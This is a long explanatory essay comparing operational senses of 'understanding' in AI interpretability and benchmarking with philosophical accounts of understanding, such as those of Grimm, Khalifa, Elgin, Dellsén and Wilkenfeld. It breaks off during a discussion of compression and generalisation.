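# What "understanding" means in interpretability research and in philosophy

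## Who is said to understand what, and how can two people agree on the facts and still disagree?

Research on artificial intelligence uses the word "understanding" in more than one sense. In interpretability research, which examines what happens inside neural networks, the word is usually tied to something a researcher can test, such as whether a model passes an exam, whether a measurement of its internal states reveals a property of the text it is processing, or whether someone can correctly predict what it will do next. Philosophers mostly reserve the word for a cognitive achievement, often described as grasping how things fit together, and they disagree about what that achievement requires. Readers can therefore easily mistake a result about one sense for a result about the other.

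The word "understanding" can also apply either to a machine or to the people studying it. "The model understands chemistry" is a claim about a machine, while "we understand the model" is a claim about people. A single text can address both. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review how far scientists can explain such systems and then ask whether the systems themselves understand anything, and their title fits either topic. Researchers are often candid about the limits of their own understanding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work", although people design the procedure that trains them. This could be true whether or not the networks understand anything.

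In a footnote to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish their topic from the related question of whether people can come to understand the world with the help of a language model. They think the answer depends partly on how much understanding the model has.

### A system and a target

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a schema that separates these claims. They treat understanding as a relation in which a system S understands a target T, and they ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify both. In "the model understands chemistry", S is a model and T is chemistry. In "we understand the model", S is a group of people and T is the model.

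S has to be specified carefully. "Do large language models understand language?" is about a whole class of systems with a common architecture, while "Does GPT-4 understand English?" is about one model whose training is over. If that model has a web connection, or a person who gives it hints step by step, then S is a model with resources. One can also treat the model and its helper as a unit and ask whether the pair understands, much as one might ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness without expecting any single scientist to. If a model solves logic puzzles only when a person supplies the intermediate steps, its success is evidence about the model with help, but poor evidence about the model alone. S is even harder to identify in commercial products, because many of them route each query to one of several underlying models, and an outside researcher may be unable to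 tell which one produced the answer.

Even a single trained model may be too coarse a choice of S. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a language model's answers. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next panel. Some jurors bring real expertise to the evidence, while others count how often a name comes up. The jury reaches one verdict, though no juror ever grasped the whole case. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

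T must be specified with the same care. "Language" might mean word meanings or English syntax. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also distinguishes whether a language model understands human language from whether it thereby understands the world that people talk about. The two questions need different evidence, and Freeborn attributes some of the confusion in the debate to conflating them.

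### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Two people who agree on S and T can still disagree after seeing the same results. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary computer programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time.

LOOK-UP contains a table of how far an object was observed to fall in one second, in two seconds, and so on for a finite list of times. Given a time, it returns the matching entry. EQUATION instead computes the distance d from the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², which follows from Newton's laws, where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres, and for three seconds 44.1 metres.

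The formula leaves out air friction, so a real object can fall a shorter distance than the formula gives. A table of measured distances includes that effect. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

The two scientists in the example, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, can disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark can argue for LOOK-UP on the ground that test performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode can argue for EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, a relation that is at best implicit in LOOK-UP's table. They agree on the scores and on how both programs work, so running the test again would not reduce their disagreement.

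They differ over the role of the test. Dr Benchmark treats the result as *constitutive*, meaning that passing is what understanding consists in, or part of it. Dr Decode treats it as *evidential*, a sign of understanding that can mislead. Fever is a rough parallel. A raised body temperature is what a fever consists in, whereas flushed cheeks are only a sign of one and can also come from running. Anyone who treats a test as evidential needs a *linking assumption* to get from the result to the understanding. Here it might be that programs which predict falling distances well usually do so because they represent the law. Dr Decode knows that this assumption does not hold for LOOK-UP, and so does not count the 83% as evidence of understanding.

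Dr Benchmark's verdict also depends on the choice of test. If the scientists ask for a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION computes an answer and LOOK-UP has none to return. Someone who thinks understanding is a matter of performance can therefore side with EQUATION, provided that performance includes new cases. Separating the two positions cleanly requires a table without gaps. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined something close to this, a machine that mimics intelligence using an enormous memorised table of inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz discuss it under its usual nickname, "Blockhead". If such a machine matched a reasoning system on every question anyone could put to it, only someone who cared how it worked inside would have grounds for ranking it lower. Real systems are less extreme, but Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour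 may run very different computations, one relying on robust regularities and the other on brittle shortcuts.

Dr Decode also has to deal with an awkward case from Chen and colleagues, who imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Even an accurate internal representation seems a poor candidate for understanding if it doesn't help the person apply the law.

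A sense of "understanding" is *operational* if it is defined by a test. The name goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" for measuring it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). AI researchers seldom go that far. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers usually measure a model's understanding by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and that it is often unclear whether the score is supposed to be the understanding or a sign of it.

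Researchers also use operational senses of "understanding" for themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making process as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By this definition, a researcher can understand LOOK-UP completely, because anyone who has read the table can predict every output. This holds even if Dr Decode is right that LOOK-UP itself has the shallower understanding of falling objects.

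People appeal to more than scores and internal structure. In another example from Chen and colleagues, four scientists argue over whether an AI system understands anxiety.

- Dr A cites excellent benchmark results, which matter most on an *ability-based* account, where understanding consists in what a system can do.
- Dr M has found internal layers that correspond to key features of anxiety, which matter most on a *model-based* account, where understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how its target works.
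- Dr E looks at the system's history, on the view that a representation or an ability counts only if it came from the right kind of connection to the target.
- Dr P asks whether the system experiences anything like anxiety, on the view that some understanding needs subjective experience.

Chen and colleagues treat history and experience as requirements one can add to either main account, so a demanding critic could insist on all four. They also think the scientists will talk past one another, however much evidence they bring, until they say which account they hold.

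### Is it only a quarrel about a word?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces such disputes less to the evidence than to different assumptions about what understanding requires. This might suggest that defining the term would settle them.

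Queloz and Beckmann resist that conclusion. They sort the disputants into "anthropomorphisers", who apply the word freely to models, "deflationists", who want only statistical or mathematical descriptions, and "indifferentists", who think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. To argue against the last two groups, they describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case, receives an unexpected diagnosis, and must decide whether to trust it. The model's 95% score on a medical benchmark doesn't settle this, since it could have relied on superficial cues. Its record on similar cases would be more useful, but which cases count as similar depends on the cause of the disease, which she is trying to find out. So she has to ask whether the diagnosis tracks causes and symptoms or only the usual patterns of medical texts. A deflationist can call this a difference between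 two kinds of pattern-matching. Queloz and Beckmann reply that this distinction serves the same purpose as the one between understanding and parroting, under another name.

The argument makes a good case that the doctor needs more than a score, but it is less clear that everyone needs the same thing she does. A person who wants to know how far a stone drops in two seconds, and has a table with a careful measurement for two seconds, should use the table. For a time that nobody has measured, only EQUATION is useful of the two programs. Chen and colleagues leave room for this, since they endorse no single account of understanding and allow that several senses of the word may be legitimate and may diverge. Even after people define the word, somebody still has to find out what the machine can do and what it has inside.

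### What there is to measure inside a language model

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a piece of text that may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. For each stretch of training text, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. We can infer little from the training task about how a model performs it. Keller and Eisenmann compare this to evolution, where goals as simple as survival and reproduction have led to elaborate social behaviour.

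The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates based on the preceding text. The list for "bat" might start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier. An *activation* is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training.

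A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. *Decodability* is how accurately the probe predicts that property. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations or the weights that researchers make to see how the output changes. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe on its own establishes only a correlation, and researchers need an intervention to test whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe found.

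A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one property, such as being about a particular bridge. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activation values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept. Barez and colleagues also require it to be causally relevant to that concept's presence or expression, so someone who reports finding a feature for honesty would be claiming more under their definition.

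A *circuit* is a set of connected components in a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers draw it as a diagram, with components or features as the nodes and the information flow between them as the edges. A *world model* is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain, such as the positions on a game board, and that the network uses to produce its behaviour. Dr Decode would take a circuit that computed falling distances from the law as a reason to say that the network understands falling objects. The researcher who worked out that circuit would know something about the network, which she could use to predict what it will do.

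## What do philosophers mean by understanding?

Philosophers have developed their accounts of understanding mainly for people, and they often begin by contrasting it with knowing isolated facts. A person can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little. Understanding usually involves connecting one thing to another, such as spilled coffee to the knee that bumped the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars argue that the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because Plato and Aristotle used it for a systematic grasp of things and their causes.

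The verb "understand" takes several kinds of object. *Understanding* (Grimm 2009) compares three sentences: Mary understands that her class starts in an hour, Mary understands why the coffee spilled, and Mary understands the New York City subway system. In the first, "understands" means little more than "knows". The second is about *explanatory understanding*, which is understanding why something is so. The third is about *objectual understanding*, which is understanding a subject matter or a system. To understand the subway system, Mary has to know how its parts depend on one another, not just a list of facts about stations.

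Philosophers disagree about whether objectual understanding adds anything to explanatory understanding. Khalifa argues in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* that it adds nothing of philosophical importance. Baumberger (2011) thinks it does, and in *Types of understanding* gives the example of eighteenth-century biologists, who classified animals without trying to explain why any species existed. Their classifications still picked out real similarities and supported good predictions, such as whether an unfamiliar animal was warm-blooded. If those biologists understood something about the animal kingdom, a person can have some objectual understanding without an explanation.

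### The feeling and the state

For many years philosophers of science distrusted the notion of understanding. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation a respectable topic in the field, worried that the word meant little more than a sense of familiarity. Bad explanations can produce that sense too, and conspiracy theorists often feel that they understand a great deal. Hempel wrote of such explanations in 1966 that "however satisfactory these answers may be psychologically, they are not adequate" for science, which needs claims that people can test against experience.

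Michael Friedman replied that knowledge is also partly psychological, since knowing something involves believing it, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim added that we want explanations because we want to understand, so a theory of explanation can hardly leave understanding out. Henk de Regt later distinguished understanding from the feeling of understanding, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Suppose a climate scientist tells someone that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet, and the listener has a strong "aha" feeling. As Baumberger points out, the listener still doesn't understand the warming if she can't say how it depends on the gases, or what would have happened if their concentrations had been different. Another person might work all this out without having that feeling.

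People also misjudge their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedalling moves a bicycle when we are very wrong. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa suggests that an "aha" moment is a case of believing that one knows an explanation, so the feeling can mislead because the belief can be false.

### Relations among beliefs, or dependencies in the world

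Suppose a metal bar has rusted and someone wants to understand why. On Hempel's model, she needs an argument that concludes that the bar rusts. Its premises describe the moisture in the air and the composition of the bar, and state a law that connects them to rust. Kim called this view *explanatory internalism*, because the person grasps logical relations among statements she accepts. According to an *explanatory externalist*, the person grasps how the rusting depended on the moisture, which is something outside her own beliefs.

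Jonathan Kvanvig counts as an internalist on this classification. In his view, people understand a subject when they grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections among the pieces of information that make it up. He also requires that the information be true, at least in its central parts, and that the person's way of putting it together fit her evidence.

*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) gives an example that shows why coherence alone isn't enough for understanding. Someone finds her refrigerator warm, notices that it is unplugged, and concludes that this is why it stopped. In fact, a short circuit stopped it, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. Her beliefs are coherent, but she doesn't understand why the refrigerator stopped. Grimm is willing to call what she has "subjective understanding", a grasp of an account that fits her other beliefs about the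 world. Objective understanding also requires the account to be more or less correct.

Externalists can still give mental representations an important role. John Greco distinguishes the *object* of understanding from its *vehicle*. When a visitor uses a good map to grasp the layout of Midtown Manhattan, the streets are the object of her understanding and the map is the vehicle. The distinction matters for false theories. A historian can perfectly understand phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of burning and heat, but she will learn rather little about heat from it.

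Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* gives a precise version of the externalist idea. On this account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations involving that phenomenon, or the parts of it that matter in the context. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands. A model here is a structure plus an interpretation. For example, the Lotka-Volterra equations become a model of predators and prey only when someone specifies which variable stands for the number of predators and which for the number of prey.

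Dellsén's dependence relations include causes and also non-causal relations, such as the way Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates's death. A good model shows where dependence is missing as well as where it exists. Which parts matter varies with the occasion, so a physician and an ecologist who both want to understand human mating will need different models. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that these conditions don't ensure that a scientist grasps the right sort of dependencies. Dellsén deliberately uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation a mind has to the model.

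### What it takes to grasp something

In an example from Grimm, he gets into his 1991 Volkswagen and finds all the gauges dead. His mechanic tells him that a bad ignition switch is the cause. Grimm then has an excellent reason to believe this, but no idea how an ignition switch could have such an effect. More testimony might not help. Similarly, a mathematics student can accept every step of a proof because she trusts her teacher, and still fail to see why the theorem is true.

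Grimm proposes that the missing element is the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, an ability the philosopher James Woodward connects with explanation. Someone with this ability could say whether the coffee would have spilled if the knee had hit the table more gently or missed it. Grimm compares this with grasping by hand. A person can get to know a simple system of levers by moving one and watching what the others do. Grasping a system mentally means being able to anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others.

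In later work Grimm puts the point in terms of *dependency maps*, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changes in a variable Z bring about changes in S, which bring about changes in R. Someone who has grasped this map expects a change in Z to change R, but doesn't expect a change in R to change Z. A person could recite the arrows correctly without being able to form these expectations, much as one can recite the rules of chess and be unable to follow a game.

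Alison Hills describes a similar ability as "cognitive control". Her example is moral. It may be right to give money to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, but someone could accept this on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how the duty bears on the gift. Let p be the claim to explain, here that giving is right, and let q be the reason for it. On Hills's account, a person who understands why p believes that p and that q is the reason, and in suitable circumstances she can do six things:

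- follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives;
- explain why p in her own words;
- infer p, or that p is probable, from q;
- make the corresponding inference in a similar case, where the reason and the conclusion are slightly different;
- give q as the explanation when she learns that p;
- give the right explanation in a similar case.

The abilities that involve similar cases do much to distinguish understanding from memorisation. A person could manage most of the others by memorising a short speech about charity, but she would not know how to answer if someone asked whether she also ought to help a neighbour whose house had flooded.

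Daniel Wilkenfeld first proposed that understanding something is being able to manipulate a representation of it for various purposes. He later argued, in *Understanding as Compression*, that understanding consists in holding information in a compact form from which one can regenerate what one needs. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of formal logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician instead remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy, and reconstructs the rest.

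Under Wilkenfeld's formal condition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more information of a useful kind about it from an accurate and shorter description. She also needs some sense of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld measures a description's length by adding the length of a general hypothesis about the data to the length of the particular data described in terms of that hypothesis. For a long sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, the rule "it alternates" and the first digit are enough. The formula in the EQUATION program is similarly compact, since one line gives a distance for any time.

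One might object that some shortcuts compress information without helping anyone understand it. A run of identical symbols in a proof is easy to store as a rule, but the rule doesn't explain why the theorem holds. Wilkenfeld answers that his account is about people, who could hardly store a whole proof by such tricks. This seems right about human memory, but it makes much of the account depend on which kinds of compression humans find useful. He also considers his six-year-old daughter, who learns that he is late because a meeting ran long. She can work out almost nothing more from this, yet she seems to understand why he is late. On his account, she has some understanding, but less than his spouse, who has sat through such meetings and can work out what probably happened.

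In *Scientific Understanding*, Höhl describes two layers in De Regt's account. Scientists first need to understand a theory, which means being able to use it. They can then understand phenomena by building explanations with the theory. De Regt calls a theory *intelligible* to a group of scientists when its qualities suit their skills. His test is whether they can recognise characteristic consequences of the theory without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell straight away that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

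The scientists' explanation must also be internally consistent and fit the empirical evidence. Since skills come from training, a theory can be intelligible to one community and opaque to another. De Regt thus keeps a role for the kind of intuitive ease that Hempel distrusted, but he means ease in drawing conclusions, which other people can check.

In Chen and colleagues' terms, Hills's account is ability-based and Dellsén's is model-based, unless one defines grasping as an ability. Wilkenfeld's later account requires both a stored representation and a process that uses it.

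### Is this more than knowing an explanation?

Kareem Khalifa thinks philosophers have made too much of these abilities. As a first approximation, he defends the view that a person understands why p if and only if there is some q such that she knows that q explains p. To understand why the bar rusted, she needs to know that it rusted, that there was moisture in the air, and that the moisture is linked to the rust in the right way. Khalifa accepts that people need abilities to run controlled experiments, for example, or to judge which of two explanations is simpler or covers more cases. But he claims that understanding takes no abilities beyond the reliable ones a person already uses in coming to know a correct explanation.

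Mark Newman uses a pair of cases to argue that understanding takes more than knowing facts. One person has learned by rote that an airplane can fly because of the difference in air pressure above and below its wings, but she can't explain how a hang-glider stays up. Another person can extend the explanation to hang-gliders. Newman concludes that the second person has know-how that no amount of factual knowledge provides. Khalifa replies that the second person just knows more facts. She knows that a pressure difference also explains the hang-glider's flight, and she probably knows in more detail how the pressure and the flight are connected.

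Emily Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion by looking at ordinary knowledge. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to track its colour, so that she would have noticed if it had been green. If even this knowledge involves an ability to respond to changed conditions, then such an ability cannot be what distinguishes understanding from knowledge.

Baumberger doubts that more knowledge would always be enough for understanding, since a person could have all the additional facts and still be unable to apply them in a new situation. Khalifa could reply that such a person only repeats the explanation and doesn't really know it. But then knowing an explanation would require more than most people mean when they say that the owner of the Volkswagen knows why his gauges are dead.

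Grimm suggests a way to accommodate both sides. A child can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because an authority told her, or because she sees that it couldn't be otherwise. Both beliefs can be knowledge, but the second also involves grasping. If understanding is knowledge of this richer kind, Khalifa is right that it is knowledge and Hills is right that testimony is often not enough for it. I don't think this fully resolves the dispute, since someone still has to explain what grasping adds, but it makes the two positions seem closer than their slogans do.

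Khalifa also explains what makes one person's understanding better than another's. A leading atmospheric physicist and a first-year student may both understand why the sky is blue, but the physicist knows many more of the factors involved and how they are related. Khalifa calls all the correct explanations of something, together with the relations among them, its *explanatory nexus*. Other things being equal, the person who grasps more of the nexus understands better. So does the person whose grasp is closer to scientific knowledge, which Höhl summarises as the result of considering plausible explanations, comparing them by scientific methods, and forming beliefs accordingly. How much understanding is enough depends on the setting. Khalifa knows that pressing the pedal makes his car move, which is adequate on the road but not in a repair shop.

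### Can a false theory provide understanding?

Philosophers call a state *factive* if a person can be in it only when the relevant claims are true. Knowledge is factive, and most philosophers think explanatory understanding is too. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and an owner who blames an arsonist doesn't understand why it burned down. This condition is harder to apply to understanding a whole subject, because even experts have some false beliefs about their subject. Kvanvig therefore requires only that most of a person's account be true, including everything central to it.

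Catherine Elgin argues that this is still too strict. Copernicus's theory was a major advance on Ptolemy's, even though its central belief that the earth travels around the sun in a circle was false, since the orbit is an ellipse. Elgin makes the same point about a child who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, she says, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but the child understands more than someone who thinks that humans didn't evolve. A factivist who requires true central beliefs seems to have to say that neither Copernicus nor the child understood anything about the subject.

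Kvanvig thinks we use the word "understanding" as a courtesy in such cases. We also talk about "the current state of scientific knowledge" while conceding that some of it is false, and nobody concludes from this that a person can know something false. Baumberger finds the comparison unconvincing. Once we learn that the orbit is not circular, we stop saying that Copernicus knew it was, but we still say that he understood something about the motion of the planets.

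But people sometimes take back claims to understand. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student gets a bad grade and decides that she didn't understand the subject after all. This is a good argument against the view that truth doesn't matter to understanding. It is weaker against Elgin, who can point out that Copernicus's theory was at least closer to the truth than the one it replaced.

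Her other argument concerns idealisations, the deliberate simplifications in scientific theories. The ideal gas law describes a gas made of perfectly elastic point masses that do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but physicists use the law to explain how real gases behave when the difference is negligible, for example at high temperature and low pressure. The falsehood is central to the explanation, and physicists have no plan to remove it. Linda Zagzebski gives an example closer to Dr Decode's program. When we calculate how fast an object falls in a vacuum, we usually ignore the gravity of everything except the earth. The full truth is much more complicated, and she thinks we understand more, for most purposes, by leaving it out.

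Pritchard replies that a scientist can accept an idealisation without believing it. A physicist who uses the gas law doesn't think molecules are points. She knows she is working with a useful fiction, and would understand gases less well if she took it literally. Kvanvig similarly suggests that her understanding includes information about how the model relates to reality, in particular how far it is idealised. Baumberger objects that climate scientists don't know exactly where their models diverge from the climate, yet surely understand something about global warming.

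Pritchard's reply seems right to me for the gas law, but it does little for Copernicus, who really believed in circular orbits. A factivist could say that Copernicus understood only the part he got right, that the earth goes round the sun. But as Baumberger notes, a central falsehood is connected to much of the rest of a theory, so it is hard to say what would be left after removing it.

Several philosophers avoid a sharp line by treating truth as a matter of degree. For Dellsén, a less accurate model can represent more dependencies, and a person who grasps it may understand more as a result. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) also treats understanding as graded. It requires a person to be sufficiently committed to a theory, and says she understands its subject to the extent that she can use the theory, the theory answers to the facts, and her commitment is justified. On a graded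 account, one can rank Copernicus above Ptolemy and below Kepler. Both accounts let context determine how inaccurate a model can be before we should say that someone doesn't understand at all.

### Can a person understand by luck?

Most philosophers think that a true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963. In a standard example, a person looks at a field, mistakes a woolly dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the dog. Her belief is true and reasonable, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

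Kvanvig argues that someone can understand something even if her beliefs about it are true by luck. He imagines a reader who learns from a book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries. Everything in the book is true, and the reader grasps how it fits together, but her beliefs are true by luck. Kvanvig says that she has understanding but lacks knowledge. He thinks that when we ask whether someone understands, we are more interested in how she has combined her information than in how she got it.

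The example is ambiguous, as both Pritchard and Grimm have noticed. On one reading, the book's author made everything up and happened to be right. Pritchard calls this *Gettier luck*, because the reader's belief comes from a faulty source and is true only by chance. On the other reading, the author did careful research, but nearly every other book on the shelf was full of errors. Pritchard calls this *environmental luck*, because the reader's source is reliable but she could easily have picked a bad one. The usual illustration is a driver who sees a real barn in an area where most of the apparent barns are painted fronts.

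Pritchard thinks the difference is decisive. Suppose, in the burned house example, that someone invents a story about faulty wiring to deceive the owner, and by chance the story is true. Pritchard denies that the owner now understands why the house burned down. But if she happens to ask the only reliable source in town, when everyone else would have told her something plausible but false, he says she understands the fire but doesn't know why it happened. If he is right, understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

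Grimm disagrees with both Kvanvig and Pritchard. His example against Kvanvig is Albert, who has unknowingly taken a hallucinogenic drug and "sees" his dog bump into a table and knock over a vase. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. Albert is right about the cause and the effect, but it seems wrong to say that he understands why the vase fell, since he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat.

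Grimm uses a case from John Hawthorne to argue against the idea that environmental luck separates knowledge from understanding. Six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books has the right answer. If someone asks which child knows the capital, most people will choose the one whose book said Vienna, even though that child was lucky. So knowledge, like understanding, is compatible with environmental luck, at least sometimes. When the luck is more conspicuous, it becomes doubtful that the person has either. Someone who believes twenty books of lies about dinosaurs and space exploration, and then an accurate one about the Comanches, doesn't clearly know or understand much about the Comanches.

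Grimm also describes a case where environmental luck seems to rule out understanding. A blacksmith likes to place chestnuts on a hot anvil and touch each one with his hammer just as the heat makes it explode. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself breaks the chestnut. A visitor, Becky, correctly concludes that the hammer broke it, but she would have concluded the same on all the other days, when the heat was the cause. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered.

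Baumberger holds the opposite view, that explanatory understanding is compatible even with Gettier luck. We don't ask how somebody learned to fix a computer before agreeing that she knows how to fix one, and he thinks the abilities involved in understanding are similar. Grimm sees the appeal of the comparison but argues that knowing how to do something is also a kind of knowledge, so understanding could resemble know-how in being compatible with luck and still be knowledge.

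According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of ordinary people's judgements have given mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck. I suspect the disagreement depends largely on what one takes grasping to be. If grasping is a set of abilities, it seems to matter little whether someone acquired them by luck. If it is knowledge of an explanation, how someone acquired it matters as much as it does for any other knowledge. Dr E's interest in an AI system's history raises a related issue.

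### What each account requires

| Philosopher | What a person understands | What she needs | Truth and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | A subject matter | A grasp of the connections within a body of information, in keeping with her evidence | Central claims must be true; survives both kinds of luck |
| Grimm | A system, or why something happened | The ability to anticipate how changes in one part affect the others | The representation must be more or less correct; in his 2006 paper, as vulnerable to luck as knowledge |
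| Hills | Why something is so | Cognitive control, shown in six abilities | The explanation must be correct; survives at least environmental luck |
| Pritchard | Why something is so | A grasp of how cause and effect are related, from a reliable source | The explanation must be correct; survives environmental luck only |
| De Regt | A phenomenon, by means of a theory | An explanation based on a theory that she has the skills to use | The explanation must be consistent and fit the evidence |
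| Khalifa | Why something is so | Knowledge of a correct explanation, and no further special ability | The explanation must be correct; as vulnerable to luck as knowledge |
| Elgin | A subject matter | A coherent body of information that she can apply to new cases | Some central claims may be false |
| Dellsén | A phenomenon | A grasp of a model of its dependence relations | The model must be accurate enough for the context |
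| Wilkenfeld (later account) | Almost anything | A compact representation and the ability to generate useful information from it | The representation must be accurate |

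## What do behavioural tests of a model's understanding measure?

Behavioural tests of understanding measure what a model produces, not how it produces it. Most are benchmarks, and Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For example, a model that does well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

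Researchers used to draw narrower conclusions from test results. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a program sorts X-ray images well, nobody concludes that it understands vision. People expect it to do well on more images of the same kind, and worry about how it will do on different ones.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly. We can conclude from fairly weak assumptions that it would get about 95% of similar questions right. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), it is enough that the questions are independent of the model (so developers did not train it on them), that they are independent random draws from one pool, and that there are many of them. With 1,000 questions, the model's score on the whole pool is very likely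 within about one and a half percentage points of 95%.

A claim about chemistry in general also requires that the model do about as well on other chemistry tests, including ones with different scoring rules, and that the tests cover what matters in chemistry. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. Broader conclusions require more assumptions in A.

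So far the conclusion is still about performance. That is enough for someone who thinks understanding chemistry consists of performing well across it, but anyone who treats good performance as evidence of understanding also needs an assumption about what usually produces such performance.

### What a finite test leaves open

Block's enormous lookup table shows why she needs that assumption. Any exam has a finite number of questions, so a table could list the right answer to each and get the same score as an expert chemist. A longer exam doesn't remove the problem, because a longer table could match it.

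Block's lookup table would be impractical for open-ended conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different strings of twenty words. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, the table would need 10⁴⁰ rows. Block's example therefore shows that good answers don't logically guarantee a particular kind of process behind them, but not that they are poor evidence of one. A lookup table is much more practical for a benchmark, since a few thousand questions and answers fit easily on a phone. Kearns notes that models are sometimes trained on benchmark questions and get unrealistic scores by memorising them.

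The same difficulty arises without any table. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) compares benchmark scores to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that they are "grue". A thing is grue if it is either green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. The two hypotheses differ only on emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

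A high score on a set of legal questions could reflect general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions about a text the examiner supplies, or skill at answering questions from familiar sources. These explanations can predict the same answers to every question in the benchmark but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current cases. Reynolds points out that more questions of the same narrow kind may not help to choose between them.

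### New cases

To check that a model has not just memorised answers, researchers usually test it on cases it was not trained on. Freeborn thinks much of the dispute over machine understanding has turned into "proxy battles", in which researchers argue about something easier to measure, such as whether models generalise or only memorise, and whether they extrapolate or only interpolate.

A system memorises when it stores its training examples, and generalises when it picks up regularities that let it predict new ones. Early theoretical arguments suggested that large networks would mostly memorise, since a network with more adjustable weights than examples can in principle memorise each example separately. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues found that modern networks could learn randomly assigned labels perfectly, even though there was no pattern to find. The same kind of network did well on new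 cases when the labels were real, so the capacity to memorise a dataset doesn't show that a network has done so.

What a network has learned can also change without affecting its training score. In *grokking*, a network gets all its training examples right, continues to train for a long time, and then suddenly improves on new examples. Its training score is perfect before and after, so only its score on new examples shows the change.

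Freeborn makes the contrast precise with the measure of description length that Wilkenfeld also uses. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

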